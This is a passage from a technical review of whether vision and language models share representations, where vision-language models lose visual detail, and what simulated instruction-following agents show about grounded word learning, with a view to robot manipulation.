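Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions were limiting agreement, by having a model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Agreement rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how the models ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within a single ImageNet class, they reached 77–85%. The claim that vision and language models agree only on coarse categories is therefore fair for short web captions, but a little too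 strong for captions that describe each picture at length.

Instructions often depend on finer differences than those between pictures in the same class. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a brown dog chasing a red ball or a blue one. Yoon and colleagues compared images with correct captions, unrelated captions and near misses of this kind, using four measures of similarity between representations. Unrelated captions scored clearly lower than correct ones, but near misses scored almost the same, which they attribute to the measures rather than the models. They then trained small networks on top of the frozen models, with the near misses as wrong answers, and report that this reliably aligned the image and text representations. A low score, or one that doesn't separate correct captions from near misses, therefore doesn't show whether the models lost a detail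 or the measure failed to detect it.

### The replies of autumn 2026

Koepke and colleagues had also found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer come with closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the neighbour score against DINOv3 was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones.

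They also found that the agreement appears mostly in the networks' later layers, though it is never strongest in the last one. About 100 of the thousands of dimensions in a language model's vectors capture most of it. On clean captions, separately trained models scored above 0.3, against roughly 0.5 for two models of the same type. CLIP's image and text encoders scored lower than the separately trained pairs despite being trained together, so a neighbour score is evidently a poor guide to how well two encoders can work together. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and $k=10$ for their main results. They therefore recovered the trend in the setting where Koepke and colleagues accept that models share coarse structure, but did not overturn the result at 15 million.

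Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, took a different approach and proved when separate training must give the same representation. Their theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by giving similar vectors to two inputs that belong together, while a second term in the loss stops all inputs from getting the same vector. Let $z$ be a scene, $g_m(z)$ its photograph or its caption, and $f_m$ the best possible encoder for that type of data. Then

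$$
f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h(z)
$$

where $h$ is one representation of scenes that both encoders share and $Q_m$ is a rotation (or reflection), which changes the coordinates but leaves all distances and angles alone. The proof is short. The loss depends only on which scenes the training pairs together and on the resulting vectors. If images and text pair the same scenes equally often, the two training runs are solving the same problem, so they reach the same solution, provided that the problem has only one solution up to rotation.

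The theorem assumes that every caption identifies its scene completely, as the argument of Huh and colleagues did. In practice, it suggests training a text encoder on pairs of descriptions of the same scene, whereas a language model learns to pair the beginning of a text with its continuation. A text and its continuation share an author's style as well as a subject, and in this theory no image encoder can match the part of a vector that records style. Balestriero and LeCun tested this approach with a text encoder of 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, it scored 0.184 for agreement with DINOv2. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154, and a next-token model of the same size as the text encoder, trained on the same texts, scored 0.111.

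The small encoder never processed a picture, but its training drew on images indirectly. The data grouped texts by the image they described, and an image-captioning model had written two of the three texts for each image. The encoder's score of 0.184 is an average of three runs, and a fourth run with a different loss setting reached only 0.121. Still, the comparison with the next-token model used identical texts, so it is good evidence that the training objective matters as well as the amount of text. On 5,000 pairs from another dataset, the encoder again beat the large language models, scoring 0.161 against about 0.11. Nobody has yet shown that its lead holds among millions of pairs.

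Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether the models use their representations in similar ways. For each word, they computed the direction in a language model's internal vectors that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each class in 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet without text. They then fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on about 585 class names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a class to the classifier's patch vectors multiplied the odds of that class by about 20. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model showed an effect, both from language to vision and from vision to language.

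By this measure, the word vectors of the two kinds of model match up to a rotation, but only in part. On a logarithmic scale, the effect was 20–23% of what the receiving model's own vector achieved. About two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related classes, and the intended class rose above all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. This again suggests that the models agree much more on the kind of thing than on the particular one. The method also failed for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which have no built-in classes to predict and are the image-only encoders robot builders are most likely to use.

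### Joining frozen models with a linear layer

A more practical test of agreement is to connect two frozen models and see how well they work together. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a single linear projection from an image encoder into a language model was enough to produce good captions and answers to questions about images. The matrix $W$ in LLaVA is the same kind of projector. One matrix can't do much computation, so its success suggests that the two representations were already similar.

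Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, disagree. They start from a fact of linear algebra. Let $v_i$ be the image vector for concept $i$ and $w_i$ its word vector. A matrix that takes every $v_i$ to $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$
\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0
$$

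If a matrix maps image vectors to word vectors, and the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the word vectors must add up in the same way. One study tested this using pictures for 746 concepts and analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models placed the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. Many of the analogies concern countries and capitals, which are hard to photograph, so these results are weak evidence about everyday objects such as mugs. When vectors have more entries than there are concepts, some matrix will usually fit every pair exactly, even if the analogies fail, so the matrix has to be tested on concepts it was not fitted on.

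In their second experiment, they tested that directly by training connecting layers between a frozen image classifier and the frozen language model GPT-2, leaving out all image-text pairs that mentioned certain concepts, such as pizza or umbrella. Each model could handle these concepts on its own.

| System | Concept left out | Concept included |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images to text, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
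| Describing images, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA with an image-only encoder, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The figures are the share of test images in which the system detected the concept. The small systems' connecting layers behaved much like a dictionary with no entries for words absent from their training data. The larger system did better but still missed most of the concepts.

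This is hard to reconcile with Murphy and Brostow's rotation, which carried over, if weakly, to classes it was not fitted on. One possible reason is that an ordinary connecting layer has too much freedom. Balestriero and LeCun joined DINOv2 to a text-trained decoder to caption images, and fitted three different connections on the same 30,000 image-caption pairs from the Flickr dataset. They scored the output by its similarity to human captions. On new Flickr pictures, an unconstrained matrix did slightly better than a rotation (0.531 against 0.504). On pictures from another dataset, the rotation scored 0.802, the unconstrained matrix 0.635 and a two-layer network 0.585. The two-layer projectors now in use may fit their training pairs but lose structure that the two models already share.

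For robot builders, the result of Gideoni and colleagues supports the second objection by Durante and colleagues, that systems joined from frozen parts may be worse at linking information across modalities. Web captions cover common objects such as pizzas and umbrellas, so a vision backbone trained on billions of captions will rarely encounter a household object that was missing from its training data. A part made for one factory is probably missing, even if the language model was trained on its manual.

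### Sentence vectors learned through action

All these comparisons involve models trained on collected images and text. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) compared language models with an agent that learned words only by learning to follow instructions. The agent moves through BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. It learned to imitate 10,000 demonstrations in which a scripted bot carried out instructions such as "pick up the blue key". Some layers of its image encoder were pretrained on ImageNet, but its word vectors were not pretrained, so only the demonstrated actions shaped them. The trained agent succeeded in 85% to 95% of episodes, depending on the task.

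Milano and Nolfi then computed the same neighbour overlap between the agent's instruction vectors and those of other models. At $k=15$, the overlap with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek was 0.70 to 0.73, not far below the 0.83 to 0.93 among those language models. The overlap with CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from images, was much lower, at about 0.31. They conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared ways of organising meaning.

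There were only 108 instructions, every combination of six verb phrases, six colours and three objects. With 107 others to choose from, chance at $k=15$ is $15/107$, or 0.14. The score is well above that, but it depends heavily on $k$:

| $k$ | Chance ($k/107$) | Agent and the three language models | $k/21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.48 |
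| 15 | 0.14 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.71 |

The scores in the third column come from the paper's table, which gives slightly lower values at $k=15$ than its main text. The last column shows the scores expected if the agent and a language model had the same group of 21 neighbours for each instruction but ordered that group independently. The two columns match closely. Each colour and each verb phrase occurs in 18 instructions, so a group of about this size could arise if both models sorted the instructions largely by one word. The experiment used random vectors as its baseline, but vectors that count the words in each instruction would have been a more demanding one.

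Action alone can teach an agent to group instructions much as a language model does, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of learning produce the same meanings. Milano and Nolfi caution that the instructions were simple, the world was tiny, and similar organisation does not mean identical grounding. The agent also learned from a bot's recorded behaviour, so this is only partly a case of situated learning.

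### Agreement and fine detail

If separately trained vision and language models share categories, fewer captioned pictures are needed to link a robot's words to what it perceives. In the idealised setting of Balestriero and LeCun, $k$ suitable picture-caption pairs are enough to determine the rotation between the two models' $k$-dimensional vectors.

None of this helps with the direction of the mug's handle, which captions rarely mention. Balestriero and LeCun count the camera's viewpoint as a "nuisance", since every dimension an image encoder uses for it lowers the highest possible agreement with text. They add that a model that acts through a camera must still keep track of viewpoint. An image encoder that agreed perfectly with short captions would lose the handle's direction. DINOv2 learns to match crops that share a viewpoint and lighting, which doesn't require it to discard either. By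 this reasoning, its disagreement with language models may be part of what makes it useful for reaching.

However, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders and found that those whose encoders agreed more with the language model tended to do better on four tests of simple visual failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. Some of the encoders had learned from captions, which could improve both the agreement and the answers, and the team did not show that raising agreement reduces failures. All the tests also required answers in words. For a robot arm that has to approach from the correct side, checking whether the encoder's vectors show where the handle points is more useful than a high neighbour score.

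## Is visual detail lost by the image encoder or ignored by the language model?

The usual way to check whether an encoder's vectors show where a handle points is to train a linear probe on them. Let $z$ be the vector for an image. For each possible answer $c$, here "left" or "right", the probe computes a score

$$
s_c=w_c\cdot z+b_c
$$

and picks the answer with the higher score. Training adjusts only $w_c$ and $b_c$, so a probe that is right on new pictures shows that a weighted sum can extract the handle's direction from the vectors.

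A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the vectors may encode the detail in a form the probe can't detect. Suppose the vectors have two entries, and that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean left while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean right. No weighted sum of the entries separates the two cases, but their product does. One safeguard is to try a more flexible probe as well. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) did this for the image encoders of six vision-language models, and the more flexible probe gained at most 0.02 in accuracy over the linear one.

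A successful probe doesn't show that the later layers use the information. The probe also has an advantage over the model, because it trains on many labelled examples of one question, which the model has to answer without that training. And a probe can learn some tasks from accidental patterns in long vectors. *A failure of Imagination* checked for this by retraining its probes on a randomly initialised network, where they did much worse.

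### Simple tests that models failed

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks a five-year-old could do, such as counting how often two lines cross or judging whether two circles overlap. Four leading models of the time averaged 58% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. For two of the tasks, the team then trained linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models, using 8,880 images of circles and 4,410 of lines.

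| Model and encoder | Task | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Model's own answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP) | Line crossings | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP) | Two circles | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B (SigLIP) | Line crossings | 100% | 100% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B (SigLIP) | Two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.6% | 50% |

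In these two tasks, encoders with no access to the question still kept the information needed to answer it. This counts against the team's suspicion that the models failed because the encoder processes the picture before the question arrives. The team did not probe the other five tasks. Probe scores also depend on the training examples. A probe trained on nearly touching circles worked on circles further apart, but one trained on widely spaced circles did poorly on close ones.

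Newer models have nearly solved BlindTest. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports about 97% for three versions of Qwen3.5, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.5% for the earlier Qwen3-VL. Harder tests have replaced it. On the 388 questions of *BabyVision* (2026), adults scored 94.1% and the best model 49.7%. Alibaba Cloud later reported scores of 52.3% and 43.3% for its largest Qwen3.5 model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses 85 items that require repeated looking, such as tracing the order in which lines cross. GPT-5.5 solved nine of them and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three people averaged 96%.

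A robot needs to know which way the mug's handle points, and models also vary in how well they read direction. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on eye-test symbols pointing in different directions. In their fast modes, GPT read 97% correctly and Gemini 43%. Each model's errors clustered on one direction, and Gemini gave the same answer 96% of the time when asked again, so repeating the question would rarely expose a mistake.

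A wrong answer can come from either the image encoder or the language model. *CueClash* (2026) narrowed down the source of errors about three-dimensional relations between objects by giving models the same facts in different forms. From the image alone, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 82% and GPT-5.5 78%. With the objects' coordinates added as text, they scored 93% to 96%. The models could therefore reason well enough about positions they were given, and most of their errors came from extracting positions from the image. For GPT-5.5, adding depth as a picture raised the score by one point, while adding it as text raised it by eleven.

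### Detail that reaches the language model and goes unused

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors that each layer of a language model stores for an image and that later words can retrieve. In the models they studied, the image comes before the question, so these vectors don't depend on what the user asks. The researchers used the vectors directly to solve visual tasks, then gave the model the same tasks as questions. On 234 questions about which picture shared a painting's style, the vectors gave the right answer to 81% and the model to 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The vectors were right and the model was wrong on a third of these questions, but on only 7.5% of 200 questions about matching points between photographs.

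One explanation for the gap is that models handle visual detail by naming it. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, marked a point in one picture and asked which of four points in a second picture matched it. Some points had common names, such as a bicycle's pedal. Others did not, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. The team repeated the test with familiar shapes, such as stars, and with randomly generated squiggles. For comparison, they skipped the model's answer and chose the option whose internal vectors were most similar to those of the marked point. This needs no training, though they report the best layer, which flatters it somewhat. The results for Qwen3-VL 8B were:

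| What the model had to match | Internal vectors | Model's best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 68.6% | 65.3% |
| Points without names | 61.6% | 47.9% |
| Familiar shapes | 100% | 99.9% |
| Squiggles | 86.1% | 57.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped with named points but lowered the squiggle score from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions. Shahgir and colleagues then taught the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL a name for each squiggle, in tasks that involved no matching. Its accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29% to 63% when the names were random strings, and to 86% when they were ordinary words such as "cup".

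The same model could learn to compare shapes without naming them, but its general training had not taught it to. After training on 1,000 pairs of pictures in the matching task, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles of similar complexity and 99.4% on simple mazes, a kind of shape it had not trained on. It scored 62.8% on the most complex mazes.

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, found a similar gap for surface slant, which varies continuously. They generated pictures of two dotted surfaces meeting at a fold, where only the spacing and shape of the dots reveal how steeply the surfaces slant. Asked for the angle, models mostly gave one of a few values, such as 0° or ±45°, whatever the picture showed. More detailed prompts and worked examples didn't help. Yet a linear probe on the image vectors entering the language model predicted the slant of 400 new pictures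 with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.89 across three models, meaning that it explained 83% to 89% of the variation in the true angles.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on labelled slants cut its average error from 48.3° to 4.7°. The linear probe had an average error of 14.5° on the same model, so it probably missed some of the slant information in the vectors. The team speculates that training on text does little to teach a model that 42° and 43° are close, since both are just strings of digits.

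Some detail may also disappear between the encoder and the language model. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) had models transcribe grids cell by cell and trained small convolutional probes on their encoders' output, taken before the layer that merges neighbouring patches. The probes stayed accurate on grids far larger than the models could transcribe, and still beat guessing at 64 by 64 cells. The models' errors could therefore come from either the merging layer or the language model. In the slant study, the vectors after merging still gave an $R^2$ of 0.83.

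### Detail the encoder drops

There is equally direct evidence that the encoder loses detail, most clearly with small things. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* lists results for the same version of SigLIP 2, joined to the same language model, at 224 and 384 pixels a side. The larger size raised the score on questions about documents from 15.7 to 24.6 and on questions about text in photographs from 37.6 to 46.6, while the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, stayed at 66.02. With patches of 14 pixels, the smaller picture gives 256 patches and the larger one 729. A handle that spans 3% of the picture's width covers about 7 pixels, or half a patch, in the smaller picture and about 12 in the larger one, and later layers can't restore any edges that shrinking the picture removed.

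Encoders also lose detail with depth. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) tested how well the vectors from each layer of SigLIP 2 could be used to identify the contents of a picture and to reconstruct it. Fine spatial detail gradually decreased in deeper layers as the features became more abstract. The slant study also found a late decline in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, where the probe's $R^2$ for slant rose from 0.33 in the first layer to 0.88 just past the middle, then fell to 0.77 in the last. *Sophon* (2026) found that the direction of one object from another was easiest to read from the middle layers of SigLIP and DINOv2, at about 85% accuracy, the same as for CLIP. DINOv2 was not trained on captions, so captions can't be the only reason this information weakens towards the output. The usual practice of taking vectors from the end of the encoder is therefore a poor choice for tasks that need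 geometry.

Captions may still contribute to the loss of visual detail. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP's text encoder kept 98% of the signal that separates colours in a sentence, but only 52% of the signal for spatial relations. Widening the text encoder didn't help. Builders of vision-language models discard this text encoder, but the image encoder learns to match its output during pretraining. If that output blurs "left of" and "right of", training puts little pressure on the image encoder to distinguish them.

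Joining an encoder to a language model can also make the encoder's output worse. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP with the version that LLaVA-OneVision's developers had fine-tuned, and the original did better on all six visual tasks. At marking which parts of a picture belong to a named category, the original scored 59.1 and the fine-tuned version 51.1. The language model's layers made up the difference on only three of the six tasks. However, the team measured the fine-tuned encoder's output after it had passed through the projector, so the projector may account for part of the loss.

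*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* suggests that both failures may occur together. It identifies 83 images for which Qwen3-VL's answers barely depended on the picture. Probes on the models' own encoders scored 0.86 to 0.91 on other images from the same pool but did worse on these 83, so the encoders may have given the language models less visual information about them.

### Whether vision training changes how models process text

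*A failure of Imagination* tested whether learning from pictures helps a model understand layouts described in text. It used short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in shuffled order. The models had to count each kind of shape from either the finished picture or the code. Qwen2.5 and Pixtral models did far better with the picture. Given only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their vectors.

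The remedy was self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. One frozen copy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the teacher, received the picture. A second copy, the student, received only the code and trained to produce the same internal vectors. With $K$ layers, vectors of length $d$, and $\hat h_\ell$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ scaled to length one, the loss is

$$
\mathcal L=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\left\lVert \hat h_\ell^{\,\text{code}}-\hat h_\ell^{\,\text{picture}}\right\rVert^2
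$$

The student never received the counting question or the right answers during this training, but it counted shapes from code better than the original model. This held in scenes with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on scenes with at most four. The improvement was smaller when the prompt already included worked examples. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. The training and test programs came from the same generator, so the student may have learned to parse this kind of code rather than to visualise in general.

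### From answering questions to acting

Most of these studies evaluate answers in words, which a robot doesn't need to produce. An action expert can work directly from the backbone's internal vectors, so a probe on those vectors is a better guide to what the expert can learn than the model's verbal answers. Training a policy on demonstrations also resembles the fine-tuning that largely closed the gap for squiggles and slants. A policy may therefore reach for a handle correctly even if its backbone can't describe which way the handle points.

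Whether the policy uses the visual detail in its vectors depends on the demonstrations. The model had to compare shapes in squiggle matching because nothing else gave the right answer. If most handles in the training kitchens point right, training does little to make the policy use that detail.

Detail lost in the encoder carries over more directly, particularly when a developer freezes the encoder. OpenVLA's encoders each produce 256 patch vectors, the same number as the low-resolution SigLIP 2 that did badly on small text. Unlike a model given a fixed test picture, a robot can compensate by moving its camera closer to the mug, but it has to find the mug first.

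Agents that operate computer screens are a closer comparison, because they must find the button or field an instruction refers to. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested 19 models on the spatial side of this task with 994 items. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 31%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general vision-language model, scored 22%, while OS-Atlas, a model of the same size built for operating screens, scored 10%. The two models also differ in other ways, but training for action evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use spatial detail.

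## Experiments with agents that learn inside simulated worlds

Most of the models described so far learned to process images and words before they learned to act. An agent in a simulated world can instead start from random weights and learn to see, read and move in one training run, because it can fail millions of times with little consequence. Such agents offer the most direct test of whether learning words through action makes those words easier to apply in new situations.

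*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from DeepMind. The agent explored small computer-generated rooms, receiving only the pixels in its view and a written instruction such as "pick the pink striped ladder". It earned a reward for picking the right object and a penalty for picking a plain pink ladder or a pink striped chair. The network had separate modules for processing images and words, combining the two and choosing actions, and training updated all of them together.

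In one experiment, an agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes, because rewards came too rarely. It began to learn once the team added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next view from the current view and the chosen action, or the words of the instruction from the view. It then learned from instructions that used 59 words for shapes, colours, sizes and patterns, and it learned new words much faster once it knew some already. Dynalang, the agent in *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), also learns by predicting future text and images, and it learned from scratch in four environments. Pretraining it on text alone helped it learn from experience later, so some separate training was still useful.

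### Lifting, putting and "not"

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) examined whether an agent trained in a simulated world can follow instructions that combine familiar words in new ways, and which features of its world help. They kept the agent simple so that the results could not be attributed to specialised components. A small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image, processes the view. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, processes the instruction word by word. The two outputs are joined and passed to another recurrent network of 128 units, which keeps track of earlier views and produces a probability for each action. All the parts learned together from reward.

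The main tests took place in a room built with the Unity game engine. The agent had a first-person view and 26 actions for moving, looking, gripping and turning objects. In the lifting test, it learned to find 43 kinds of object by name but lift only 31 of them. Lifting meant holding the object more than half a metre up for two seconds. When the team told it to lift the other 12, which included a helicopter and a vase, it succeeded almost every time. In the putting test, the agent learned to lift a set of objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It had only learned to lift the remaining ten, but it put them in the right place with over 90% accuracy without further training.

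The agent had clearly learned to combine verbs and nouns, but the movements it had to make were easy. Hill and colleagues note that lifting in their simulator did not depend on an object's shape. The simulator also drew a white box around anything within reach and a vertical line below anything the agent held. A real robot can't lift a vase with the movements it learned for a mug, so these results provide little evidence about how an agent would handle new shapes.

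Negation was harder. Each trial had two objects in the room, and the agent had to find, for example, "a box" or "not a box", meaning the other object. It trained on positive instructions for every object but on negative instructions for only some. The team then tested negation on eight objects that had never appeared in a negative instruction.

| Words negated in training | Accuracy on training instructions | Accuracy on held-out negations |
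|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When trained on six words, the agent scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a label for the other objects in its training set, without learning what "not" means. With 100 words, the gap between training and held-out accuracy shrank from 0.60 to 0.13. Similarity between objects may explain a small part of this gain, because the largest training set also included toilet tissue and a pillow, which resemble the toilet roll and cushion in the test.

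### Viewpoint and the third dimension

Hill and colleagues then tested whether a realistic world helps. They built a flat 9-by-9 grid that the agent saw from above, and used it for a smaller version of the putting task. The agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there. They ran the same task in the 3D room and trained five agents in each condition, each from different random starting weights.

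| View | Success with held-out objects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Grid centred on the agent, 5 by 5 squares visible | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Grid centred on the agent, whole room visible | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 3D room | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The agent generalised much better in the 3D room than in the grid seen from above, but no better than in a grid centred on the agent. So most of the benefit seems to come from the viewpoint and very little from the third dimension. The condition with the whole room in view also rules out the explanation that a limited view helped by forcing the agent to remember more.

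With only five runs per condition, the gain from 0.40 to 0.60 is quite uncertain. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.40. Agents scored about the same in the agent-centred grid with the whole room in view, and their scores varied much less between runs, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance. In an easier test with new combinations of colour and shape, agents scored 0.97 in the 3D room and 0.91 in the grid, a difference that could well be due to chance.

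There is a simple reason why an agent-centred view should help. In a fixed view from above, a mug two squares to the agent's right produces a different picture at every position in the room, and the network has to learn the same response for each. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as a change of coordinates. With $p_i$ for the position of object $i$, $p_a$ for the position of a chosen reference object such as the player, and $R$ for a rotation into the direction that object faces, the agent receives

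$$
\Delta p_i=R\,(p_i-p_a)
$$

Shifting the whole scene by $s$ leaves the input unchanged, because $(p_i+s)-(p_a+s)=p_i-p_a$. The agent therefore needs no training to treat the shifted scene like the original.

They compared relative with absolute object positions on 13 Atari games, with five training runs per agent. On a scale where 1 is human performance, a transformer agent scored 0.54 with absolute positions and 1.10 with relative ones. A simpler network improved less, from 0.62 to 0.77. When the team altered the games after training, for example by moving platforms, the transformer lost 30% of its score with absolute positions and 4% with relative ones. The gains depended on choosing a reference object that was relevant to the agent's decisions. These agents followed no instructions and received lists of objects instead of pixels, so the experiment doesn't replicate the putting test,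 but it is strong recent evidence for the explanation that Hill and colleagues proposed. By the same reasoning, a handle just to the left of a robot's gripper should look much the same to a camera on the gripper wherever the mug stands.

### Acting or simply seeing more

Hill and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to situated learning. They trained an agent to follow instructions such as "find a red ball" by walking up to the correct one of two coloured objects. They also trained a classifier on the same instructions to answer "left" or "right" from a single still picture, the first frame of the agent's episode. The two networks were identical except for their last layer. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent scored 1.00 and the classifier 0.80.

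The agent had two advantages over the classifier, and the experiment doesn't separate them. It could choose its movements, and it saw many views of each object, some from close up, while the classifier had one distant view per trial. Hill and colleagues describe the varied views as an implicit form of data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the same image. The classifier reached only 0.95 even on its training instructions, which suggests it had trouble making out some of the objects. A fairer comparison would give a classifier all the frames an agent collected, or let one agent watch another's recordings. If that passive learner also reached 1.00, recorded video could replace acting, and it is much easier to collect.

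Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model that learned from a child's viewpoint without acting. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, from a camera worn on the child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. They then tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. One version of the test used 22 words and frames from the child's own surroundings, and another used 64 words and pictures of single objects on a white background.

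| Model | Child's surroundings | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances paired to random frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with a random, frozen image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Chance accuracy is 25%. In familiar surroundings the model came close to CLIP despite training on far less data, so it had linked a good number of words to things without acting at all. It scored only a little above chance on the plain pictures, which are much more like CLIP's training data than the model's. From one child's experience, it could learn what a ball looks like in that child's home, but it could seldom recognise an unfamiliar ball elsewhere.

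The child's actions shaped the recordings, since the child decided where to go and what to look at, and Vong and colleagues point out that their model benefited from this. The model also made mistakes that a child's own actions might have corrected. For example, it linked the word "hand" to sand because the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand.

This experiment also compares separate and joint training on a small scale. The main model's image encoder was first trained on images without words. A version trained from scratch scored 58.3% on the child's surroundings, about three points lower than the main model, so training the image encoder first gave little advantage over training it on images and words together.

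Hill and colleagues also checked whether language was responsible for their agent's ability to recombine what it knew. In a grid with four objects of one kind and four of another, the agent had to collect only the kind that earned a reward. One version received an instruction naming that kind, and another had to find out by trying. To avoid putting the uninstructed agent at a disadvantage, the team counted only episodes in which the agent's first choice was right. Both versions coped with new combinations of colour and shape, and with longer training the difference between them almost disappeared. The team calls this result suggestive, not conclusive. Much of the agent's skill in combining colours and shapes may therefore come from learning to act on what it sees, with or without words.

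These experiments support giving an agent varied views of its world from its own position. None of them included an agent that started with a pretrained image encoder or language model, so they can't show whether an agent that learned everything together does better than one assembled from pretrained parts and then trained in the same rooms.

### Failures to generalise

Other networks trained in simulation have failed on similar tests. Ruis and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on commands such as pushing a shape of a certain colour in an abstract grid, and it failed most of their tests with new combinations. Eisermann, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation*, looked for the conditions that cause such failures, using a simulated robot arm that pushed, lifted and put down objects on a table. Their network learned to describe each action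 in words, such as "push right white football", from the arm's joint angles and images processed by a pretrained image network. It didn't control the arm. The test used combinations missing from training, such as pushing the same football left.

Every training set had 5,000 recorded actions, so only the variety changed. The ranges below are for training sets with two or four kinds of action, always with one object on the table.

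| Training set | Correct descriptions of held-out combinations |
|---|---|
| 4 objects, each with its own colour | 0% |
| 9 objects, test colours not shared with other objects | 18–27% |
| 9 objects, test colours shared with other objects | 37–49% |
| 4 objects, each in 6 colours | 63–66% |
| 9 objects, each in 6 colours | 66–67% |

A shortcut explains the failure in the first row. With four objects and two actions, the football always went right, so a network could produce "push right" whenever it detected a football and ignore the arm. This gave the right answer for about 95% of the training examples. Including examples in which other white objects, or footballs of other colours, are pushed left breaks the link between the football and "push right". Since the amount of data stayed the same, this comparison is better evidence for the value of variety than the negation test, where variety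 came from adding more words.

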